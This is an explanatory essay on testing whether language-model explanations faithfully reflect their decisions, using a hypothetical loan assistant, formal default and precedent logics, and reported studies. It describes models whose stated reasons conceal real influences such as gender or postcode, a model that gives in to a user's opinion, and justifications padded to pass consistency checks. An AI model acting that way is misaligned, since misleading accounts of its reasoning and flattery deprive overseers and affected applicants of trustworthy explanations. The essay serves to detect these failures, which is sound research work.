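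A hint test would miss this because the explanation leaves out no cause. Deleting the sentence about income wouldn't reveal it either, because the rejection would stand whether the assistant had weighed the income and found it too weak or had ignored it. *RFEval* checks that the reasoning and the answer support the same decision, and here they do.

The closest thing to a test of weighing reasons is a small experiment by Basu and Chakraborty, which used invented reviews with conflicting cues, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". Deleting a sentence of Claude Opus's reasoning changed its answer 35% of the time on these reviews and at most 11% of the time on three other kinds of task. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed a similar pattern, with 28% on the reviews and at most 18% on the other tasks. GPT-OSS-120B did not, with 30% on the reviews and 43% on arithmetic.

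So some models seem to rely on their written steps more when reasons conflict, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to check how they weigh those reasons. But if deleting a sentence changes the answer, that shows only that the sentence mattered, not that the model ranked the acting above the story or would do so if the story were better. Testing the loan assistant's claim would require varying the income and the missed payments, rather than the written steps, and checking whether the decision changes where the stated ranking implies it should.

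## Deriving tests from a formalised justification

A default theory yields a verdict for any set of facts, not only for the case that prompted it. Once a tester has formalised the loan assistant's justification, they can use the theory to predict what the assistant should decide if the application were different. The tester can then edit the application, submit it in a new conversation and compare the decision with the prediction to check whether the assistant behaves as its stated reasons imply.

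### Predictions for the loan

The loan theory has an income rule (I → Approve), a stronger payments rule (M → ¬Approve) and the bank's-fault rule, which excludes the payments rule if the bank caused the missed payments (B). Suppose the bank also has a fallback rule (⊤ → ¬Approve), which is weaker than the income rule and rejects anyone with nothing in their favour.

The table compares the theory's predictions with the decisions of an imagined assistant. The last column is invented to show how the scoring works.

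| Change to the application | Facts | Predicted decision | Imagined decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | I, M | Reject | Reject |
| Remove the missed payments | I | Approve | Approve |
| Remove the income | M | Reject | Reject |
| Add the bank's error | I, M, B | Approve | Reject |
| Change the postcode | I, M | Reject | Approve |

Removing the missed payments or adding the bank's error leaves only the weak fallback rule opposing the income rule. No rule mentions the postcode, so changing it can't alter the verdict.

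The imagined assistant gets two of the four edited applications right. An assistant that rejected everybody would also get two right, so the tester should score predicted changes and predicted non-changes separately. The imagined assistant gets one of each right, while the one that rejects everybody gets both non-changes right and both changes wrong.

The assistant's failure on the postcode test shows that something missing from its justification affects its decisions, but its failure on the bank-error test may only show that it doesn't know the bank's fault rule. Before drawing either conclusion, the tester should submit each version of the application many times, because a model can give different answers to identical applications.

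### Reasons that a single deletion misses

Many faithfulness tests change one factor at a time, which works badly when reasons interact. The theory can show which facts to change together.

When missed payments outweigh a steady income, deleting the income doesn't change the decision. That test alone therefore can't show whether the income matters. The theory implies that, among applicants with no missed payments, one with a steady income should get the loan and one without should not. If the assistant treats these two applicants alike, the income isn't the reason for approval that its justification describes.

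An assistant that rejects everyone with two missed payments could also pass this test. To check for that, the tester could raise the income in steps while keeping the missed payments. If the assistant approves the loan at some income, it is weighing income against the missed payments. If it never does, the stated ranking could still be right, since Horty's ordering ranks reasons without giving them numerical weights, but "two missed payments rule out a loan" would be a clearer explanation.

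**Two reasons that each suffice.** Suppose another applicant has a steady income, two missed payments and a recent bankruptcy, and the assistant writes that either the missed payments or the bankruptcy would have been enough to reject her. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Deleting either fact alone would not change the rejection, so testing only single deletions would make an honest explanation look false.

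Deleting both facts should produce an approval. The full set of deletions also separates this explanation from others that cite the same facts:

| Explanation | Without missed payments | Without bankruptcy | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either was enough | Reject | Reject | Approve |
| Only the two together were enough | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Only the bankruptcy was enough | Reject | Approve | Approve |

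An explanation with ten reasons has 1,024 combinations of deletions, too many to test routinely. The theory identifies the smallest sets of facts whose deletion should change the verdict. The tester can delete each of those sets, then restore one fact at a time and check that the original verdict returns.

One test presents an undercutter without its target. The bank's error should matter only if there are missed payments for it to cancel. The tester can't keep B and delete M, because B states that the bank caused the missed payments. The tester can instead replace B with the fact that the bank's payment system failed during certain months, and add a rule that payments missed in those months don't count.

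One test uses an applicant with a steady income, no missed payments and a debt large enough to outweigh the income. The theory implies that she should be rejected whether or not the payment system failed. If mentioning the failure gets her approved, the assistant is treating it as a reason to lend, perhaps as a kind of compensation. Without the large debt, the assistant should approve her anyway, so approval would not show that the failure had made a difference.

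### Stated influence and measured influence

The closest established method comes from Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*. They use a second language model to list the concepts in a question, such as the ages of two job candidates, and to change or remove one concept at a time. For each concept C in a question x, they estimate two quantities. The causal effect is

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D_KL( P(Y | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

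Here P(Y | x) is the probability the model gives to each answer, and c′ ranges over the alternative values of C. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The explanation-implied effect, EE, is the proportion of the model's explanations, across the original and edited questions, that imply C influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in the question, so a perfect score is 1.

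In one example, GPT-3.5 compared a man and a woman applying for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the candidates' genders were swapped and nothing else was changed, it preferred the other candidate, who was now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits but never gender.

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions from BBQ, a collection designed to reveal social stereotypes, and 30 from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. They collected 50 responses to each question. The brackets contain 90% credible intervals.

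| Model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence, and all three models are now old. The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and cited the question's ambiguity. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, it often chose the man who was asking for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Mentioning wealth had apparently made the model answer more cautiously, but its explanations did not mention this effect.

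The score can also penalise an honest explanation. Suppose the loan assistant follows its stated ranking exactly. Deleting the missed payments changes its decision, but deleting the income or changing the postcode doesn't. If a judge decides that the explanation cites both the missed payments and the income as influences, the CE values for the three concepts are proportional to (1, 0, 0) and the EE values are (1, 1, 0). Their correlation is only 0.5. In the bankruptcy case, every CE is zero, so the correlation is undefined. CE also has no direction, so the score can't distinguish an explanation that cites income in favour of the loan from one that cites it against. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest that future work could change several concepts at once.

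Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this measure to newer models in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. They call an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that didn't. By that definition, "the missed payments outweigh the income" is unsound even when accurate, because it cites the income, which has no effect on the answer while the missed payments remain.

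They remedy incompleteness by changing the answer. A second model deletes every concept that the explanation didn't credit, and the original model then answers the shortened question. On questions with a planted hint, this raised the faithfulness score from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. The method would remove an unmentioned postcode from a loan application, as a bank should want. But if the assistant had overlooked the bank's error, the method would delete that too, and the applicant would lose her best argument.

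### Explanations that help an observer predict

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict the model's other answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, people will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues found that these predictions were often wrong, and that plausible explanations led to no more accurate predictions than implausible ones.

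The penguin prediction relies on taking "all birds can fly" literally. A reader who treats it as a default rule and knows about penguins would predict the opposite answer from the same explanation. With a formal theory, the tester has to choose between these readings before seeing how the model responds.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much explanations help. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then asked five other models to predict the answers to similar questions, with and without the original explanation. Their measure is the normalised simulatability gain:

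NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 84%, they eliminate a fifth of the errors, so the NSG is 20%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) runs a similar comparison with human predictors as well as language models.

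Mayne and colleagues also found explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer, at rates of about 6% to 15%, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were reversed, it swerved into the men. A default theory of its explanation would contain no rule about gender, so it would predict no change, just as the loan theory does for postcodes.

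Simulatability can also be a training target. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion, and ask a second model to read the chain of thought and predict what the first model would answer without the cue. Training rewards chains that lead to correct predictions, and the model rewrites chains that don't. One trained model first argued that eating a husband's last donut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's opinion. It still gave in to the user, but a reader could now see this in its chain of thought.

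Before training, the second model detected 12% of the cases where a cue influenced gpt-oss-120b on a set of logical entailment problems. After training, it detected 87% and wrongly flagged under 3% of the other cases. Accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points when a model wrote more varied counterfactual questions. On two of the four datasets, that gain came from the answers becoming easier to predict, not from better chains of thought.

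Training also did little for cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. A combined score for detecting influence and avoiding false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favour an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Rebutting and undercutting reasons often take this negative form, so this kind of training may help least in cases where defeat is especially important.

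Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, put tests like these into a general framework. Most training scores each answer separately, but they propose scoring related answers together. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ with answers y₁ and y₂, one version of the score is

φ = 1[R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂)] − 1

The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if not. So the score is −1 if the inputs stand in relation R but the answers do not stand in relation S, and 0 otherwise. For chains of thought, they suggest editing the factors described as decisive in the chain and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. A default theory could supply R and S. For example, if x₂ is x₁ without the missed payments, y₁ should be a rejection and y₂ an approval.

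They recognise that a model can become consistent in useless ways, for example by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. A loan assistant that rejected everybody under "bank policy" would be consistent. They therefore recommend combining training for consistency with ordinary training for helpfulness. If postcodes sway the assistant, the bank would also have to decide whether to train it to disclose this or to stop using them, and only stopping would help the applicant.

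### Tests of defeat so far

No published study appears to have formalised a model's own justification, predicted what should defeat or undercut its reasons, and then tested the model. The diagnosis task from Deveci and colleagues covers both kinds of defeat, but they supply the rules, so the task does not test the model's own reasons.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) comes close to testing overdetermination. In its simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so the model chooses B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority, but B should still win on score.

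Ten open-weight models all chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right only 46.7% of the time when the answer should have stayed the same, compared with 93.1% when it should have changed. Letting them reason briefly before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Some answers seemed to exclude B, as though losing a reason for B were a reason against it. Fine-tuning on the task almost eliminated the problem there (Qwen3-14B went from 17.1% to 99.8%), but average gains on three other datasets were only 2 to 6 points.

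These models were following rules that the researchers gave them, so the results don't show whether the models' own explanations were faithful, but they are a good reason for a tester to submit an edited application in a new conversation. If the tester instead told the assistant to disregard the bankruptcy, it might approve the loan because of the retraction, even if it would have rejected the application for the missed payments alone.

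### Edits that change more than one thing

Deleting missed payments from a real application may leave a low credit score with nothing to explain it. If the assistant still rejects the applicant, it may be responding to the score. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to check their edits for side effects like this, and the check removed 42% of the factors they had planned to test. Luo and colleagues' editing model often confused the people in BBQ questions until the researchers renamed those people Person 1 and Person 2.

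*LIBERTy* (2026) describes a benchmark that generates texts from an explicit causal model. Changing one concept also changes everything that depends on it, so removing the missed payments would also raise the credit score. This keeps the edited application realistic, but the test no longer isolates the effect of the missed payments, and holding the score fixed to isolate it produces an unrealistic application. When Mayne and colleagues applied Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer records, they got medically inconsistent patients, so they instead used pairs of real records that differed in at most two features.

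A default theory makes such pairs easier to use, because it gives a prediction however many facts differ. This works only if every relevant fact appears in a rule. If the justification doesn't mention the credit score, the tester should run the edit with both the old score and a corrected one. A rejection that occurs only with the old score suggests that the assistant relied on the score without mentioning it.

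### Rules the justification leaves out

The assistant never wrote that a steady income is enough for a loan. The theory predicts approval if the missed payments are removed because it then contains no stronger reason against the applicant. If the assistant still rejects her because the loan is too large for her income, its justification omitted a reason, though the reasons it gave may be accurate. A failed prediction therefore shows that something is wrong with the justification, the added rules or the translation, but not which.

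The tester can reduce this uncertainty by making two lists of predictions, one from the stated reasons alone and one that also uses the bank's rules. The postcode prediction belongs on the first list and the prediction about the bank's error on the second. The tester should finalise both lists before the tests begin, because otherwise they could explain away any failure by adding another unstated rule.

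The assistant can also supply missing rules. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models rewrite an input so that their own answer would change, then checks whether it does. If the loan assistant changes only the size of the loan, the size may be a reason it hadn't stated. These rewrites can't replace the tester's own edits, because earlier work cited by Arcuschin and colleagues found that models often change far more than necessary or too little to alter the answer.

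### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

An explanation can predict a model's decisions well without describing how the model makes them. Suppose the assistant marks down applicants from certain postcodes, and most of those applicants have missed payments. An explanation about missed payments will then predict most of its decisions on real applications. Only unusual applicants, such as someone with a perfect payment record and a marked-down postcode, would show that the explanation is wrong.

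Mayne and colleagues provide evidence that much of an explanation's predictive value does not depend on access to the model's reasoning. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The NSG fell only from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude 4.5 family and from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5, even though the replacement explanations could only be good guesses. Self-explanations still had a small, consistent advantage, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

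Even a tester who tries every edit can't always identify the structure of the reasoning. One assistant might rank missed payments above income while another ignores income whenever missed payments count, yet both can make the same decision for every combination of income, missed payments and bank error. "Outweigh" correctly describes only the first assistant, and the tester might need evidence from inside the model to tell the two apart.

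### When a reason's force depends on context

Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons raises a more general objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) defines holism as the view that a consideration that is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another. For example, the fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it at a party but a reason not to make it at a funeral. The opposing view, which Dancy calls atomism, is that a reason always counts in the same direction.

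Lending has similar cases. A steady income normally favours approval, but it counts against an applicant to a hardship fund for people who have lost their jobs. If context can reverse a reason in this way, a theory built from one application may not apply to another. A failed prediction may then show only that the edit changed the context.

Such predictions can still be useful if holism is true. Holism says only that a consideration could count differently in another case, so some considerations may count the same way in every actual case. Holists also generally agree that specific features of the context explain why a reason changes its force. Horty's theory can represent these features with rules that exclude or re-rank other rules, as the bank's fault rule does. It could handle the hardship fund with one rule that excludes the income rule for hardship loans and another that makes income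 a reason to refuse them.

The harder problem is that holism can be used to excuse any inconsistency. If changing the postcode reverses the decision, someone could say that missed payments are a weaker reason in a wealthy area. This may be true of the assistant, but then its justification should have mentioned that the postcode affects how it weighs missed payments. A tester can accept the contextual explanation if the assistant or the bank gave it before the test, and can then check it on new applications. The predictions are also more reliable for small edits to one application than for a different kind of loan, where more of the context has changed.

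## Checking that justifications agree across cases

A bank usually keeps the applications its assistant has decided, along with the reasons the assistant gave. A tester can compare these records without editing or resubmitting any applications. Suppose the assistant rejected one applicant because her missed payments outweighed her steady income, and approved another because her steady income outweighed her missed payments. Each justification has support because it includes the ranking it needs, but the two rankings are opposite.

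Courts that follow precedent have the same problem, since their decisions are supposed to agree with earlier ones. Horty's reason model of precedent, which builds on a theory by Grant Lamond, defines what agreement requires. A court that cites a reason for its decision commits to ranking that reason above the opposing reasons in the case. Later courts don't have to apply the same rule, but they must not contradict the ranking. Priorities can therefore come from past decisions as well as from arguments within a single case.

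### The ranking implied by a decision

Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, represents a case as a triple ⟨X, r, s⟩:

- X is the set of relevant facts, called factors. Each factor always favours the same outcome.
- s is the outcome, such as approval or rejection.
- r is the rule that justifies the outcome. Its premise is the cited reason, which consists of factors in X that favour s.

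Let U be a set of factors favouring the losing side and V a set favouring the winning side. The case c then implies this priority:

U <꜀ V if and only if U ⊆ X and Prem(r) ⊆ V

The cited reason outranks all the opposing factors in the case, separately and together. So does any larger set of factors on the winning side that includes the cited reason. Because the ordering compares sets, a decision can rank income and long employment together above missed payments without ranking either one alone above missed payments.

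A set of cases is inconsistent if one case implies U < V and another implies V < U. Here are two loan decisions that contradict each other:

| Applicant | Facts | Decision | Cited reason | Implied ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Income, missed payments | Reject | Missed payments | {income} < {missed payments} |
| Faye | Income, missed payments, long employment | Approve | Income | {missed payments} < {income} |

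A program can find such pairs quickly, because two decisions with opposite outcomes contradict each other exactly when the reason cited in each was also present in the other. Dora had an income and Faye had missed payments, so their decisions contradict each other. Checking 500 approvals against 500 rejections takes 250,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every possible pair of opposing reasons would take about a trillion if there were 20 factors on each side.

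In the two loan applications from Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same debt-to-income ratio in opposite ways, which the test would have caught. The ratio and the applicant's creditworthiness were present both times, so the justifications contradict each other. A checker could have flagged them without knowing that the applications differed in religion.

### Two ways out

The bank can look for a fact that distinguishes the applicants. Faye has worked for the same employer for twelve years and Dora hasn't. If the assistant had cited Faye's income and employment together, her case would imply only {missed payments} < {income, long employment}, which is compatible with Dora's rejection. The problem is therefore the reason the assistant gave for approving Faye, and the approval itself may be fine.

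If the employment made no difference, the bank has to withdraw one of the justifications. If it withdrew the claim that missed payments outweigh income, Dora would have good grounds to ask it to reconsider. And if Faye had not been employed for long either, no choice of reasons could reconcile the two decisions, so the bank would have to change one of them.

Distinguishing facts are easy to abuse, because any two real applicants differ in something. The bank should fix its list of factors in advance, so that nobody can later add an irrelevant one, such as the colour of Faye's car. A tester can also remove Faye's long employment from her application and see whether the assistant now rejects her.

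### When past decisions settle a new case

Suppose the assistant has decided only Dora's case so far, and Gita applies with a steady income, missed payments and a large debt. The assistant could approve Gita only by citing her income, which would rank income above missed payments and contradict the decision in Dora's case. So it has to reject her. This is a fortiori reasoning. If Dora's application was weak enough to reject, Gita's is too.

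*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes a simpler model by Horty, the result model, which captures only this kind of reasoning and does not use the cited reasons. Roughly, if a new case has all the factors that supported a precedent's outcome and no additional factors against that outcome, it must have the same outcome.

Stated reasons make the constraint stronger. Suppose the assistant had first rejected Gita, citing only her missed payments. It could still approve Dora, who has no large debt, under the result model, but not under the reason model, because it has already treated missed payments as enough to outweigh an income. According to *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022), the outcome carries over to every case that contains the cited reason and no additional factors against that outcome.

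An assistant can thus avoid contradictions by citing every factor that supports its decision. If it had rejected Gita because of both her missed payments and her debt, that decision would not have constrained its decision about Dora. When every justification lists all the factors on the winning side, the reason model constrains decisions no more than the result model does. A developer who rewarded an assistant for passing this check might therefore get longer justifications instead of more consistent decisions.

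A bank's records will probably already contain contradictions, in which case a rule that demands full consistency would forbid every further decision. Canavotto develops Horty's suggestion that a new decision need only avoid adding inconsistencies. Suppose the bank leaves the contradiction between Dora's and Faye's cases in place, and Hana applies with an income, long employment, missed payments and a large debt. The assistant may not reject her by citing the missed payments alone, because that would rank them above income and employment together, and Faye's case implies the reverse. It may reject her by citing both the missed payments and the debt, or approve her by citing both the income and the employment. Canavotto proves that at least one decision is always permissible, however inconsistent the records are.

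### Explaining a classifier by precedent

Prakken and Ratsma, in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, apply the result model to automated decisions by treating a classifier's training data as precedents. They use this model because such data contain outcomes but no reasons.

An explanation can take the form of a game between two players. To defend the rejection of a loan, one player cites a similar applicant whom the bank rejected. The other replies that the new applicant, unlike the earlier one, has been employed for a long time. The first player might answer that the new applicant also has a larger debt, which cancels the advantage. If the first player can answer every objection, the precedent justifies the rejection, and the answers show which assumptions the justification needs.

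This method checks whether precedents support a prediction, not whether the explanation is faithful to how the classifier reached it. Prakken and Ratsma have no access to the classifier's workings, and they acknowledge that the explanation "can fully deviate" from them. Wrong predictions are also easy to justify this way. On a dataset about which customers cancel their telecom contracts, 96.9% of a classifier's correct predictions had a matching precedent with no relevant differences, but so did 93.5% of its incorrect ones. The average customer also had about 77 equally good precedents, so the choice of one is rather arbitrary.

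Contradictions among the precedents were more informative. The classifier scored an F1 of 0.89 on customers whose outcome no precedent contradicted, and 0.72 on the others. When the bank's past decisions conflict about an application, a loan officer could take that as a warning to look at it more closely.

### How often real data break the constraint

van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, measured how many cases in several datasets are consistent, meaning that no precedent forces the opposite outcome. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two statistical methods for deciding which outcome each feature favours.

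| Dataset | Cases | Consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people reoffended | 5,873 | 8.1 |
| Simplified version, with outcomes replaced by a fixed rule | 907 | 100 |
| Whether telecom customers cancelled | 7,010 | 59.2 or 95.6 |
| Eligibility for a fictional welfare benefit | 99,988 | 71.1 or 48.5 |

The data on reoffending come from an investigation of COMPAS, software that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. The 8.1% measures inconsistency in what people did, not in what the software predicted, and people who reoffend aren't following precedent. When van Woerkom and colleagues reduced the data to age and prior offences and replaced the recorded outcomes with the verdicts of a simple risk rule, the inconsistency disappeared.

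The percentage is also sensitive to outliers. One 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences did not reoffend, and his case alone contradicts those of 1,765 people who did. A few odd decisions could give a bank a very low score, so it should also report how many decisions it would have to withdraw to make the rest consistent. For the telecom data, Prakken and Ratsma found that removing about 11% of the cases made the rest consistent, although more than half had been inconsistent.

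### Contradictions with an innocent explanation

The welfare data show that a decision-maker can follow one rule perfectly and still look inconsistent. The benefit helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be within a certain distance if the spouse is an in-patient, and beyond that distance if the spouse is an out-patient. A long journey therefore counts against some applicants and in favour of others, but in the model each factor must always favour the same outcome. When van Woerkom and colleagues removed distance, type of patient and sex from the data and from the rule, consistency rose to 100%.

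This is Dancy's holism in practice, so a bank should check its ordinary loans and its hardship loans separately.

Records can also leave out how strong a factor was. In *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray studied 201 American court opinions on whether police had enough suspicion to keep a driver detained. Some courts found enough suspicion when the only recorded factor was that the vehicle's contents suggested drugs, while others found too little when that factor appeared alongside further grounds for suspicion. But the factor covers both a strong smell of marijuana and syringes, and the courts tended to treat syringes as weaker evidence. "Missed payments" could similarly mean two late phone bills or two months without paying a mortgage.

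Trevor Bench-Capon has raised a related objection to versions of the model with intermediate factors (for a bank, "creditworthy" might be one). Different facts can establish such a factor with different strengths. *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (Prakken and van Woerkom, 2025) replies that some of his examples really involve factors that come in degrees, which another version of the model can represent. A bank using that version would record how much each applicant owed and for how long.

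Undercutting causes another kind of false alarm. Suppose Ina has a steady income and two missed payments that the bank caused, and the assistant approves her, citing her income. Her approval seems to contradict Dora's rejection, because both cases include income and missed payments. Counting the bank's fault as a factor in favour of approval would remove the contradiction, but it would wrongly treat the fault as a reason to lend. A better method is to identify the reasons that other facts have cancelled and delete them from the record before comparing the cases.

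### Language models and precedent

The reason model suits language models better than older classifiers because language models generate reasons, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether those reasons satisfy the reason model. The studies from 2025 and 2026 address related questions. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, test how well language models draw analogies to precedents and distinguish them. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, decide credit card applications from past cases, but they use a different logic that leaves out which outcome each factor favours.

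The closest study is *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It gave models a written policy, a borderline request for a refund or similar payment, and three past cases that were nearly identical to the request. It varied the facts and recorded decisions of the past cases.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved 51.5% of the requests when given no past cases, 76.7% when given weaker requests marked as approved, and 6.4% when given stronger requests marked as denied. These shifts are consistent with a fortiori reasoning, but here they were mistakes because the recorded decisions were wrong and the model was instructed to apply the written policy. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no tendency to follow the recorded decisions.

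The facts of the past cases affected every Claude and GPT model in the study. When the recorded decisions were removed, these models approved a request 13 to 41 percentage points less often alongside cases that deserved approval than alongside cases that deserved denial. A borderline request may look worse next to a strong one.

One example shows how a consistency check could miss such a shift. A guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. When this request was presented beside weak cases, DeepSeek approved the refund all six times, and one of its justifications described the problem as an amenity that did not function. When it was presented beside strong cases, DeepSeek refused all six times, and one justification called the same problem "a minor inconvenience". A checker that took the facts from these justifications would treat them as two different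 complaints and find no contradiction, so it should take the facts from the request itself.

### Consistent but unfaithful

An assistant can pass the check while hiding what drives its decisions. Suppose it favours applicants from certain postcodes. When it rejects someone from elsewhere, it cites her missed payments. When it approves someone from a favoured postcode who has also missed payments, it cites her income and any other strengths, such as savings or long employment. As long as there is something else to cite, its justifications may never contradict one another.

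Human judges may do something similar. *Judge AI* (2026) compares GPT with judges who took part in an earlier experiment. It reports that sympathy seemed to influence the judges' decisions but that they avoided mentioning it, so their explanations made the decisions look more strictly legal than they probably were.

The bank can catch the postcode assistant by comparing two applicants who have the same recorded facts but live in different postcodes. If the assistant approves one and rejects the other, the decisions contradict each other whatever reasons it cites. One contradiction doesn't show that postcode was the cause, since it could be chance. But if the bank collects many such pairs and the approved applicants nearly always come from the same few postcodes, it has reason to test whether postcode affects the decisions.

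## Systems that compute the answer from the arguments

The checks described so far start from an answer that a language model has already given. In another approach, the model writes arguments for and against a claim and estimates how strong each one is, and a fixed formula, rather than the model, calculates the verdict. The formula has almost no other input, so the verdict has to depend on the arguments.

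*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* calls its version of this idea ArgLLMs. It works in three steps:

1. A language model writes one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it, unless it finds no valid argument for that side. It can then do the same for each of those arguments.
2. A separate prompt for each argument asks the model how compelling the argument is, from 0% to 100%.
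3. The formula combines these strengths. If the result is above 0.5, the system labels the claim true, and otherwise false.

### Weighted graphs and DF-QuAD

The arguments form a weighted graph ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩, called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework. A is the set of arguments, including the claim. R⁻ lists which arguments attack which, R⁺ lists which support which, and τ gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. Every argument ends up with a degree of strength, rather than being accepted, rejected or left undecided as in Dung's frameworks.

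Most of these systems use a formula called DF-QuAD, which works from the outermost arguments towards the claim. An argument that nothing attacks or supports keeps its base score. For any other argument, DF-QuAD first combines the strengths v₁, …, vₙ on each side:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ)

F is 0 for a side with no arguments. If s is the combined support, a the combined attack and τ the base score, then the final strength σ is

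- σ = τ + (1 − τ)(s − a) if s ≥ a
- σ = τ − τ(a − s) if a > s

For example, the claim that the bank should reject the loan application might have a base score of 0.5. The missed payments support it with a strength of 0.8, and the steady income attacks it with a strength of 0.6. The support exceeds the attack by 0.2, so σ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the bank rejects the application.

This formula assumes a view about accrual. If the applicant's long employment also attacks the claim, with a strength of 0.5, the combined attack is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. That equals the strength of the missed payments, so the claim stays at 0.5, which counts as false, and she gets the loan. If the claim had been that the bank should approve the application, the same tie would have meant she was refused.

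DF-QuAD also counts a repeated argument as a separate one. If the model states the income argument twice in different words, the attack rises to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, which overturns the rejection. Two reasons on the same side can never be weaker together than one of them alone, so DF-QuAD can't represent the case where two symptoms each suggest one disease but together suggest a different one.

### Contesting an argument

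Suppose the applicant shows that the bank caused the missed payments. A user could lower the strength of the missed payments argument from 0.8 to 0.5, which brings the claim down to 0.45 and reverses the decision. Or the user could add the bank's fault as an argument attacking the missed payments argument. With a strength of 0.9, the new argument reduces the strength of the missed payments argument from 0.8 to 0.08, and the claim falls to 0.24. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a web application that lets users do both, with a slider for strengths and buttons for adding arguments.

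The graph treats cancelling a reason as an extreme case of weakening it, which can produce the wrong decision. If the applicant had no income, nothing would oppose the missed payments' remaining strength of 0.08. The claim would end at 0.54, and the bank would reject her because of payments that its own fault had disrupted. Exclusion in Horty's theory would remove the missed payments completely, but DF-QuAD does that only if the fault has a strength of exactly 1.

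In an example from the ArgLLMs experiments, a user notices a fallacy in an attacking argument and cuts its strength from 0.9 to 0.5, which changes the claim's label from false to true, the correct answer. The developers also prove that, under DF-QuAD, strengthening an argument on the claim's side can't lower the claim's strength and strengthening one on the other side can't raise it. Users have no such guarantee when they ask a chatbot to reconsider.

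A correction may still have no effect. If one supporting argument has a strength of 1, the combined support is 1 however the user changes the others. The guarantee also applies to self-serving corrections as well as good ones. Most applicants would want to set their missed payments to zero, so the bank has to decide whose changes to accept.

### Accuracy against the plain model

Each ArgLLMs test set has 500 claims, half of them true. The table gives accuracy in per cent for graphs with one layer of arguments.

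| Claims and model | Direct question | Chain of thought | ArgLLMs, claim starts at 0.5 | ArgLLMs, claim starts at the model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 78 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| Multi-step general knowledge, GPT-4o mini | 77 | 75 | 66 | 74 |
| Medical exam, GPT-4o mini | 74 | 72 | 62 | 71 |
| Medical exam, GPT-4o | 85 | 85 | 74 | 83 |

When the claim starts at a neutral score, ArgLLMs does 4 to 12 points worse than asking the model directly. Most of the gap disappears when the claim starts at the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be true. But that estimate is the model's direct answer as a number, with no argument behind it. If the estimate is 0.9, the verdict changes only if the attack exceeds the support by more than 0.44. So the arguments have less influence on the verdict in the more accurate version.

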